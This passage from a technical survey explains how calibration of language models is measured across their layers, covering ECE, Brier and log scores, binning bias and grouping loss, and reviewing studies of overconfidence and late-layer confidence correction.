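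The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average probability and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of events that happened, then for $N$ predictions in $M$ bins

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A model that is always 95% confident and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.25. Joshi and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. This maximum can come from a bin with only a few predictions.

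Most studies of multiple-choice questions compute the ECE only for the answer with the highest probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, call this top-label calibration and point out that it ignores the smaller probabilities. Suppose a layer gives B 60% and A and C 20% each, and B is right 60% of the time, A 40% and C never. The layer is calibrated for its top answer but not for the other two. Classwise calibration tests each option separately. Joint calibration is even stricter and takes far more data, because it groups questions that received the same full set of probabilities and checks all the options at once.

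### Scores that reward true probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between probability and outcome, and the log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For yes-or-no events they are

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

$$\mathrm{Log}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower Brier and log scores are better. Always answering 0.5 to yes-or-no questions gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693. With several options, the Brier score usually adds up the squared differences over all of them, which doubles its value when there are two. The log score depends only on the probability given to the correct option.

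Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probability can't expect to do better by reporting a different number. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no control over $q(1-q)$, and the squared term is zero only if $p=q$. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 95% gives 0.27. The expected log score also splits into two terms, the KL divergence between the true and reported probabilities and a remainder that depends only on $q$. Both scores are strictly proper because only reporting the true probability minimizes the expected score.

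The ECE isn't proper in this sense. With unlimited data, true probabilities get an ECE of zero, but so does predicting the overall frequency for every question. With limited data, true probabilities can score worse than a constant prediction. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. If the ECE groups only identical predictions, each true probability forms its own group and differs from its outcome, 0 or 1, by at least 1/3, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

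Binning reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, 2025) calculate that with $n$ cases and $m$ bins, the true probabilities get an error on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, while the constant prediction gets one on the order of $\sqrt{1/n}$. With ten bins, the true probabilities score about three times worse.

A short calculation shows why constants do so well. The size of a bin cancels out of the formula for the ECE, which leaves

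$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Big|\sum_{i\in B_m}(y_i-p_i)\Big|\;\ge\;\frac{1}{N}\Big|\sum_{i}(y_i-p_i)\Big|$$

The right-hand side is the ECE of a readout that always gives the average probability, so replacing all of a readout's probabilities with their average cannot raise its ECE, whatever the outcomes are. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for other calibration measures in use. If two layers have the same average confidence and the same accuracy, the one whose confidence varies less from question to question tends to have the lower ECE.

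In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier with 1,000 classes and replaced its confidence on every image with its average accuracy on 10,000 other images. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling, and the accuracy stayed at 85%. But the predictions got worse on both proper scores, with the Brier score rising from 0.23 to 0.28 and the log score from 0.65 to 1.45. Much of the log score comes from spreading the remaining 15% evenly over the other 999 classes, which gave the right class a probability of only about 0.015% whenever the top class was wrong. The Brier score is less sensitive to such small probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score alongside the ECE.

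A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next prediction can exploit the ECE even more. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a forecaster who knows all the true probabilities and starts with a series of events that each have a 0.5 chance of happening. If more than half of them happen, the forecaster gives 0.5 to a few later events that are certain not to happen, which brings the ECE down to zero. A hidden layer has no such strategy, but a researcher who chooses a layer, token position or temperature by its ECE may similarly favour distorted probabilities.

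Some calibration measures don't have this flaw. Lu and colleagues square the summed errors in each bin instead of taking their absolute value, and divide by $n^2$. The expected score is then a penalty for departing from the true probabilities plus a sampling term that doesn't depend on the reported probabilities. Even this measure needs a small correction when the scored event is whether the top answer is correct, because a forecaster could improve the score by changing which answer ranks first. A similar problem arises when researchers score each layer on its own top token, since the event then changes from layer to layer.

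### Bins and sampling noise

Binning can make the ECE too high or too low. Suppose a bin contains predictions of 0.91 that always come true and an equal number of predictions of 0.99 that come true 90% of the time. The average prediction and the share of true events are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though both groups of predictions are off by 0.09.

Chance raises the estimated ECE because the ECE takes absolute values, so random deviations in either direction count as miscalibration. Ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads, and a perfectly calibrated readout shows similar deviations. For such a readout, a bin with $n_m$ predictions and a true frequency of $q$ has an average gap of about $0.8\sqrt{q(1-q)/n_m}$. If the frequencies are around 70% and the predictions fill ten bins equally, the expected ECE is about 0.08 with 200 questions, 0.026 with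 2,000 and 0.008 with 20,000.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 predictions in 15 bins, and found that the ECE was systematically large. This upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a readout is far off, chance is as likely to shrink the gap in a bin as to widen it, so the errors mostly cancel. Small samples can therefore make a well-calibrated layer and a mediocre one look more alike than they are.

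Singh and colleagues' smallest dataset has 90 test articles. Mistral-7B, one of their three models, gets 74% of them right and has an ECE of 0.075 at its last layer. A perfectly calibrated readout with that accuracy would on average have an ECE of roughly 0.04 if all its predictions fell into one bin, and up to about 0.12 if they were spread evenly over ten. The measured value is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. Singh and colleagues treat their results on this dataset as indicative only.

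The number of bins can change the ranking of models. Lu and colleagues compared versions of one image classifier from different stages of training and found that the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they used 2,000 bins instead of five. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive bounds on the bias for both kinds of bin and use them to choose the number of bins.

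Equal-width bins are especially awkward for comparing layers. A late layer may put most of its predictions above 0.9, where they share one bin, while an earlier layer's predictions spread over all ten. The earlier layer's ECE is then noisier, and more of the late layer's overconfidence and underconfidence cancels out within the shared bin and is missing from its ECE.

Judging whether two layers really differ requires a measure of uncertainty. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides one for a version of the ECE that squares the gaps. A simpler method for comparing layers is to resample the test questions with replacement and recompute the difference between the layers each time. Because the layers answer the same questions, much of the random variation from the choice of questions affects both and cancels in the difference.

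### Probabilities close to zero

The log score needs no bins, but it has no upper limit. If a layer gives the right letter a probability of one in a million, that question alone adds 13.8 to the total, which raises the average by 0.14 in a test of 100 questions. The same prediction raises the average Brier score by 0.01. Early layers can easily produce probabilities this small under the logit lens.

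We can separate this effect from the rest of the score. The probability of B is the total probability of the letters multiplied by B's share of that total, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$-\ln p(\mathrm{B})=-\ln p(\text{A, B or C})-\ln p(\mathrm{B}\mid\text{A, B or C})$$

The layer in the table above gives the answer letters a total of 30%, including 18% for B, so a question whose answer is B contributes 1.71 to the log score. The low total for the letters accounts for 1.20 of this, and the choice among them for only 0.51. Log scores over the whole vocabulary may therefore fall from layer to layer mainly because later layers give the letters more total probability.

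A probability of exactly zero for the right answer makes the log score infinite. Chidambaram and Ge ran into this with two common recalibration methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, both of which can output zeros. Setting a minimum probability avoids infinite scores, but the score then depends on the minimum chosen. A right answer at the minimum contributes 13.8 if the minimum is one in a million and 27.6 if it is one in a trillion.

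### Picking the best of many layers

A researcher who picks the layer with the lowest ECE on the test data will tend to overstate its advantage, because the measured values would differ by chance even if all the layers were equally well calibrated. In a model with 32 layers, if these errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.015, the lowest ECE would be about two standard deviations, or 0.03, below the average. Neighbouring layers share most of their hidden state, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller than this.

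For maths questions in eight languages, Zhou and colleagues list the ECE of the last layer next to the lowest ECE of any layer. The last layer is one of the candidates, so the lowest ECE can't be higher than the last layer's. In a separate analysis, they chose a single layer on one set of questions and tested it on another, averaging over 20 random splits. On the maths questions, this layer lowered the average ECE for languages other than English from 0.38 to 0.25. Because it was tested on questions that weren't used to choose it, the improvement isn't due only to selection. For English, the ECE rose from 0.15 to 0.18, at least partly because the same layer had to be used for every language.

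*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on every layer of 12 models and divides its data into three parts. The researchers fit the probe on the first part, use the second to convert its output into probabilities and choose the layer, and reserve the third for the final test. They choose the layer by log score rather than ECE, which avoids favouring a layer merely because its confidence hardly varies. They caution that their curves over the layers are meant for choosing a layer and don't independently estimate how well calibrated the probe will be on new data.

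### What recalibration can and cannot remove

Suppose 90% of the statements in one half of a test are true, and 10% of those in the other half are. An early layer gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The output gives 0.99 to each statement in the mostly true half and 0.01 to each in the mostly false half.

Half of all the statements are true, so the early layer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. The output is overconfident by 9 points in both halves, so its ECE is 0.09. But the early layer carries less information about which statements are true, because its predictions don't distinguish the two halves as the output's do. The output therefore does better on both proper scores, where lower is better. Its Brier score is 0.0981, compared with 0.25 for the early layer, and its log score is 0.470, compared with 0.693.

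To see where these numbers come from, we need three quantities for each statement. $S$ is the probability that the readout gives. $C$ is how often statements with that value of $S$ are true. $Q$ is how often statements are true given all the available information, written $X$, which in this case is the half the statement belongs to. The error of a single prediction is then the sum of three differences:

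$$S-Y=(S-C)+(C-Q)+(Q-Y)$$

If we square both sides and average, the cross terms vanish, because $C$ is the average of $Q$ over statements with the same $S$, and $Q$ is the average outcome $Y$ over statements with the same $X$. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

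Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit this three-way split to a 2015 paper by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach. The grouping loss is the price of giving the same probability to cases that the available information could separate. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the split for any proper score and for any chain of increasingly detailed information. For the log score it becomes

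$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln S_Y]=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(C\,\|\,S)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,C)\big]+H(Y\mid X)$$

where $S_Y$ is the probability given to what happened and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once $X$ is known. The grouping loss now has a direct interpretation in information theory: it is the amount of information about the outcome that $X$ contains and $S$ does not.

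| | Early layer | Output | Output after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | **0.25** | **0.0981** | **0.09** |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **Log score** | **0.693** | **0.470** | **0.325** |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

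Recalibration replaces each probability with another according to a fixed rule, such as "whenever the readout gives 0.99, report 0.90". The best possible rule replaces $S$ with $C$, which removes the calibration loss. No such rule can reduce the grouping loss, because all cases with the same $S$ get the same new probability. Temperature scaling is enough for the output in the example, since dividing the logits by 2.09 turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.01 into 0.10. The early layer has no calibration loss to remove, and any rule applied to its constant readout gives another constant.

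AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The early layer scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the output scores 0.9. Temperature scaling doesn't change these values, since it keeps yes-or-no probabilities in the same order.

The early layer's perfect calibration depends on the event we score. If we follow Zhou and colleagues and score the model's final answer, the output assigns 99% to answers that are right 90% of the time, and its ECE is still 0.09. The early layer assigns only 50% to the same answers, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.40. The Brier and log scores do not change for either.

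In practice, $C$ has to be estimated, and estimating it from limited data can make predictions worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated several credit risk models with a flexible curve fitted on separate data. For the average of two models, the log score worsened from 0.52 to 0.75, while the Brier score rose only from 0.17 to 0.18. They attribute this to step-like distortions in the fitted curve. Temperature scaling is less prone to such problems because it fits only one number, but it can't correct every pattern of miscalibration.

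The split also suggests a way to measure calibration without bins. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a recalibration rule on some of the data and record how much it improves the score on the rest. The true calibration error is the improvement that the best possible rule would give, so the recorded improvement is, on average, a lower bound on it, whereas the binned ECE is usually biased upward. Their method extends this approach from proper scores to the absolute gaps that the ECE measures.

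The grouping loss is harder to measure because $Q$ is unknown. But if we score two readouts on the same questions and define $X$ the same way for both, they have the same irreducible uncertainty. After we recalibrate both well, any remaining difference in their Brier or log scores is a difference in grouping loss. In the example, that difference is $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$.

We can partly choose what $X$ includes. An exam question has a fixed answer, so if $X$ is the full text of the question, $Q$ is always 0 or 1 and the irreducible uncertainty is zero. If $X$ is the hidden state after layer 20, $Q$ is how often the answer is right among questions with that hidden state, and the grouping loss measures what the readout misses in that layer. Grouping losses for layers 20 and 30 are not comparable if each uses its own hidden state as $X$, because the irreducible uncertainty then differs too.

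Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for the grouping loss of a single readout. They divide cases with similar confidence into regions by their other features, then check whether the event happens more often in some regions than in others. Suppose a readout gives 0.7 to every answer in a set, and 60% of the answers are right in one half of the set and 80% in the other. The readout is calibrated on this set, but its grouping loss there is at least 0.01 on the Brier scale. The method also corrects for binning, which inflates the grouping loss by lumping different confidences together. Even if the regions don't differ, the readout may still be missing something that a different division of the same cases could reveal.

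## How calibration changes from layer to layer

When language models answer English exam questions, their upper layers often become overconfident after accuracy levels off, and the last few layers then reduce that confidence. For questions in other languages, a layer somewhat before the last often has the lowest calibration error. These findings come from studies with different models, readouts and scored events. Recalibration sometimes removes the earlier layers' advantage.

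### Overconfidence followed by correction

Joshi and colleagues applied the logit lens to four open models with 32 layers each and scored every layer on its own answer. Their main test was MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They divided the questions into four groups of about 3,000 to 4,700 each.

In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy stays near 25% until layer 22, then rises and levels off at layer 25 or 26. The ECE rises until about layer 28 and falls over the last three layers. Reliability diagrams show overconfidence around layer 28 that then shrinks. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, and they found it in the other three models too.

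| Model (layers numbered 0 to 31) | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

In Llama-3-8B, accuracy levels off about eight layers before the ECE begins to rise, so a layer that can pick the right answer isn't automatically overconfident. The answers may still change after accuracy levels off, because a later layer could correct some wrong answers and replace an equal number of correct answers with wrong ones.

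Joshi and colleagues write in an appendix that they treated the probabilities of the option letters as the model's distribution over the choices, which may explain why the first layers do as well as guessing among four letters.

The pattern is less clear outside MMLU. Joshi and colleagues also used four smaller tests on grammar, cause and effect, the sentiment of film reviews, and common misconceptions. On these, Phi-2's accuracy keeps rising until about layer 28, so a lower ECE may simply reflect better answers. Llama-3-8B does so poorly on most of them that its curves are not very informative, although a late correction appears on the cause-and-effect questions.

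Singh and colleagues found the same rise and fall when three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, judged whether news articles from three collections, PolitiFact, LUN and GossipCop, were real or fake. ECE falls in the last layers in all nine combinations, but the output can still be badly calibrated. On LUN, LLaMA ends with 87% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016. On GossipCop, which is harder, it ends with 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0.173, and Qwen ends with 62% and 0.289.

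### Changing confidence by adding a vector

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden states that might produce the correction in Phi-2. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the hidden state, scaled each change to length one, and averaged them:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\ell=29}^{31}\frac{h_\ell-h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert h_\ell-h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the hidden states in the upper layers:

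$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\eta\,\hat c,\qquad \eta>0$$

In Phi-2, Joshi and colleagues found a single vector that could be used to lower the ECE without reducing accuracy. They computed it from the humanities questions in MMLU, but it also worked on the other MMLU groups and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The same method brought no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, although these models, like Phi-2, correct their confidence in late layers.

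Even in Phi-2, the vector may not control confidence specifically. Adding a vector that favours no particular answer letter makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it, which reduces the differences between the letters' logits. This is similar to raising the temperature, and it would improve calibration at any overconfident layer. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether the direction matters.

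Another idea is that models regulate confidence through components of the hidden state that the unembedding nearly ignores. Joshi and colleagues tested this by removing the 5%, 10% and 15% of the unembedding's components with the smallest singular values. Accuracy hardly changed, and the calibration errors rose in some cases and fell in others, so these components seem to have some effect but don't account for the correction.

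### When an article's style changes

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the correction still works when an article's style changes but its facts do not. They used four sets of rewritten articles, with fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real news in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. Averaged over the four sets, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and the ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On the most damaging set, all nine combinations did worse than guessing, with accuracy between 31% and 41%.

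They also compared articles with versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in four tones. Across all models and collections, objective and neutral versions changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while sensational and emotional versions raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. An alarmist tone may make real articles look as fake as fabricated ones. However, all the rewrites came from one model, and unusual text might make these models overconfident on any task. Singh and colleagues suggest asking for the topic of the same rewritten articles as a control.

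They say the late correction fails on the rewritten articles, with confidence staying near 95% through the upper layers. But their final-layer results suggest that the last layers still lower confidence, though by far too little. For LLaMA on LUN, the average accuracy on the four rewritten sets is 49% and the average ECE is 0.335. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so it is at most 82%, compared with at least 85% on the original articles. Confidence is therefore at least three points lower on the rewritten articles, while accuracy is 38 points lower.

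### English and other languages

Zhou and colleagues compared calibration across languages in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families. Their main test was MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. They also used Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. Each prompt included eight worked examples in the same language before the question.

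For LLaMA3 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), the output's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMMLU is 0.046 in English and averages 0.231 in the other languages. Seven of the eight model families are worse calibrated outside English. The gap is smallest in Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages. The exception, Olmo3, is badly calibrated in every language and slightly worse in English.

In LLaMA3, ECE for English falls steadily across the layers and is lowest at the last one. For most other languages, it is lowest in the late intermediate layers, starting at about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. At layer 29 of LLaMA3, ECE is more than 0.13 lower than at the last layer for German and more than 0.16 lower for Hindi, but slightly higher for English. ECE also dips before the last layer in a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

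Some of the reported ECE values are hard to reconcile with the other results. LLaMA3 gets 23.1% of the Chinese questions right with an average confidence of 23.2%, and Zhou and colleagues say that its confidences cluster around that level. This should give an ECE near zero, but they report 0.419, the highest of any language. Giving nearly empty bins the same weight as full ones could produce this. English still has a better Brier score, which doesn't use bins, at 0.176 compared with an average of 0.230 for the other languages.

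The Chinese results also show that confidence can be low because the model gives some of its probability to tokens other than the four answer letters, and not only because it is unsure which option is right. If the probabilities of the four letters summed to one, the largest would be at least 25%, but average confidence is 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. In some languages the output may hardly ever be an answer letter. Mistral-7B gets only 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, when guessing would give 25%. Zhou and colleagues caution against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include these languages.

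They repeated the comparison of languages with two other ways of scoring the output. One scores the full text of each option and rescales the four results to sum to one, which avoids the problem with letters. English remained better calibrated than the other languages, so the gap between languages doesn't depend only on missing letter probability. But this check used LLaMA3's output, so it doesn't show how rescaling would affect the comparison between layers.

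### Choosing layers and recalibrating them

Zhou and colleagues tried to use the better-calibrated layers as a practical source of confidence estimates. Their method always takes the answer from the last layer and changes only the confidence attached to it. They chose the layers on one set of questions and tested them on another.

The simplest method uses the one layer with the lowest average ECE across all languages. For LLaMA3 on MMMLU, this lowers the ECE from 0.224 to 0.143. Averaging the distributions of all layers that are better calibrated than the last one lowers it further, to 0.118. A third method, the Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), uses a separate group of layers for each language and lowers it to 0.060.

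These improvements could come from a better scale alone, so the last layer should also be recalibrated for a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues did this with temperature scaling and with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve that never reverses the order of the probabilities. The table shows their results for the last layer and the best single layer.

| Model and test | Layer | ECE, temperature-scaled | Brier, temperature-scaled | AUROC | Brier after isotonic regression |
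|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, MMMLU | Last | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.641 | 0.226 |
| | Best single | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.714 | 0.208 |
| LLaMA3, Belebele | Last | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.690 | 0.191 |
| | Best single | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.713 | 0.174 |
| Aya, MMMLU | Last | 0.154 | 0.238 | 0.683 | 0.220 |
| | Best single | 0.093 | 0.225 | 0.667 | 0.225 |
| Aya, Belebele | Last | 0.107 | 0.172 | 0.729 | 0.164 |
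| | Best single | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.668 | 0.190 |

In LLaMA3, the intermediate layer still has a lower Brier score after either kind of recalibration. It also has a higher AUROC, which means it better separates right answers from wrong ones. Applying the same change of scale to every question can't produce that improvement in AUROC.

On MMMLU, by contrast, Aya's intermediate layer has a lower ECE and Brier score than its last layer after temperature scaling, but the last layer has the lower Brier score after isotonic regression. The last layer has the higher AUROC. Its high ECE on MMMLU therefore came largely from a confidence scale that one temperature couldn't correct. On Belebele, the last layer is better on every measure in the table.

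An intermediate layer of Aya may have looked better calibrated than the output simply because its average confidence was closer to the accuracy. On MMMLU, the output has an average confidence of 77% but only 49% accuracy. Early layers usually give the model's final answer very little probability. If average confidence rises from near zero to 77%, it has to pass 49% on the way. A layer with average confidence near 49% can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no better than the output's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

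The same argument doesn't explain LLaMA3's results. Its output is underconfident on MMMLU, with an average confidence of 36% and an accuracy of 43%, so confidence doesn't have to cross accuracy before the last layer. Its gain in AUROC may instead arise because the output gives varying amounts of probability to tokens that aren't answer letters, which makes the probability of the chosen letter a noisy measure of confidence. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one at every layer would show how much of the gain remains.

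A single temperature or curve for all languages is also crude, because confidence may need to be raised for some languages and lowered for others. LACE with temperature scaling reaches an ECE of 0.043 for LLaMA3 on MMMLU, but it fits a separate temperature for each language, while the last-layer result in the table uses one temperature for all 15. We would have to fit separate temperatures for the last layer too to measure how much the choice of layers contributes.

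A separate temperature for each language would not explain all of LACE's improvement. In the 70-billion-parameter model, LACE without further recalibration raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.79 and lowers the Brier score from 0.221 to 0.158. Because Zhou and colleagues average the results of individual languages, separate temperatures would leave the output's AUROC almost unchanged. In the Llama models, the combined intermediate distributions contain a signal about correctness that the probability of the final answer lacks. This comparison uses only one number from the output, so the signal may still be present in the last hidden state or elsewhere in the output distribution.

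### Why the English curves differ

Joshi and colleagues found that the ECE for English questions rises and then falls across the layers. Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA3's ECE in English falls all the way to the last layer. The results differ partly because Zhou and colleagues score the probability that each layer gives to the model's final answer.

Suppose a model answers 60% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and we rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to sum to one at every layer. The top letter at an early layer is almost random. A late layer already gives the model's final answers but is overconfident, and the last layer corrects the overconfidence.

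| | Early layer | Late layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the layer's own answer | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence in its own answer | 27% | 80% | 62% |
| **Gap for its own answer** | **2 points** | **20 points** | **2 points** |
| Probability given to the model's final answer | 25% | 80% | 62% |
| **Gap from the 60% accuracy of the final answers** | **35 points** | **20 points** | **2 points** |

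The gap rises and falls if we score each layer's own answer, and falls throughout if we score the final answer.

The scored event probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Once the layers agree on the answers, both methods score the same probabilities, so both should show the late overconfidence. In the example, the probability of the final answer also has to pass 60% as it rises from 25% to 80%. With enough layers in between, the gap would nearly vanish around 60% and then grow again, whereas a steadily improving curve has no such dip.

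Two differences in method could account for this. Zhou and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, while Joshi and colleagues used none. Zhou and colleagues' formula for decoding a layer also omits the final normalisation. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so without normalisation the earlier layers would produce smaller logits and less confident predictions, which could hide an overshoot in the upper layers. Decoding one model with and without normalisation on the same prompts would test this.

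### What trained readouts show

The late correction might also look different with a tuned lens, because Joshi, Singh, Zhou and their colleagues all decoded hidden states without a trained map. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. At layer 5, the logit lens ranks the correct next token first 8.6% of the time, while the tuned lens does so 16.2% of the time. At the last layer, both reach 39.0%. These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, but they show how much an intermediate layer's apparent performance depends on the lens.

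A tuned lens could reduce the late overconfidence because it is trained to match the model's output. If a hidden state after layer 28 already determines how much the last layers will lower confidence, a good enough lens can make the same adjustment there. The lens can't fully reproduce the adjustment if it depends on information that later layers bring in from other tokens.

Correctness probes and other trained classifiers produce another pattern. Wang and Zhang (2024) trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks and found that calibration error followed a U shape, lowest in the middle layers and rising again towards the output. They attributed the rise to later layers compressing the information too much. Joshi and colleagues contrast these results with their own, but note that they studied a different type of network and used a different type of readout.

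*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) helps to separate these two explanations. Kale trained correctness probes on five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions on factual recall, logic and mathematics. The probes read hidden states from before and after the model answered. In all three subjects, calibration error was typically lowest around layers 16 to 24 and often rose in the final layers. Probes that read states from after the answer had lower errors through most of the network.

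With trained readouts, calibration changes across layers in a similar way in image networks and language models, so the readout may matter more than the type of network. A logit lens uses the model's own scale for converting hidden states into probabilities, so it shows when the last layers change that scale. Each probe learns a new scale from labelled answers, so a probe at layer 20 may be well calibrated even if the model's own decoding of that layer is not. Probes therefore can't show whether the model corrects its confidence in later layers.

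Kale's results show only roughly where the error is lowest, because the probes are eight layers apart. The same layer number also falls at different relative depths in different models. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but less than halfway through Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. For each subject, Kale used 60% of the 1,800 questions for training and the rest for testing. With only about 1,080 training examples, the error may be higher at some layers because the probe fitted noise, not because the hidden states had lost information.

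### Before and after post-training

Most models that people use have been post-trained to follow instructions rather than just continue text. This often makes their output overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but the ECE rose by 13.1% and the Brier score by 6.5%. Using the chat format that the tuned models expect added another 2.7% to the ECE.

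*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in five pairs of models tested on 22,267 factual questions. The base models have an ECE between 0.017 and 0.097, and the post-trained ones between 0.262 and 0.400. The exact sizes of these differences are doubtful because the paper's tables conflict. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, one table gives 55% accuracy on two collections of questions combined, while another gives 32% and 49% on the two separately. But calibration is worse after post-training in both sets of results.

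Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the layers where this confidence arises. In Mistral-7B, they measured the difference between the two highest logits at each layer. The difference stays below about 0.3 until layer 26 and then grows to more than 4 within three layers. The pattern looks much the same for right and wrong answers, and for the base and post-trained versions.

This need not contradict the late correction, because Huang and colleagues looked only at answers that ended with a probability of at least 95%. This excludes any answer whose probability the last layers had reduced to below 95%. It also makes the base and post-trained models look more alike, because they differ mainly in how often they reach 95%. The curves can show when very confident answers form, but not how calibration changes across all answers.

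In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, without restricting the comparison to confident answers. At each layer, they decoded both versions' probabilities for the four answer letters and measured how far apart the two distributions were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

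The base and post-trained versions are very similar in the early layers. If they eventually give the same answer, they remain similar through the intermediate layers, but the post-trained version ends up more confident. If they give different answers, their distributions separate sharply at an intermediate layer. Post-training therefore seems to raise confidence in answers that the base model would also give, and to change some answers earlier in the network. The similarity in early layers is weaker evidence, because a logit lens may show no useful preference among the answer letters in either version.

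Luo and colleagues measured calibration only at the output, so their curves don't show whether post-training weakens the late correction. Singh and colleagues found that correction in three post-trained models but didn't test the base versions. A direct test would compare the ECE of each model's base and post-trained versions at every layer, using the same questions and the same readout.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that much of the miscalibration in a post-trained model's output can be corrected by rescaling it with a single temperature. On MMLU, the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.108, which a temperature fitted on labelled answers lowers to 0.015. Their own method reaches 0.029 without labelled answers. It fits the temperature by comparing the post-trained model with its base version, both in the final probabilities and in how the prediction develops over the later layers.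 For Gemma-3-27B, a temperature fitted on labelled answers lowers the ECE from 0.238 to 0.052. An intermediate layer that is better calibrated than such an output may therefore lose that advantage once the output has a suitable temperature.

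## Why readouts from earlier layers are miscalibrated

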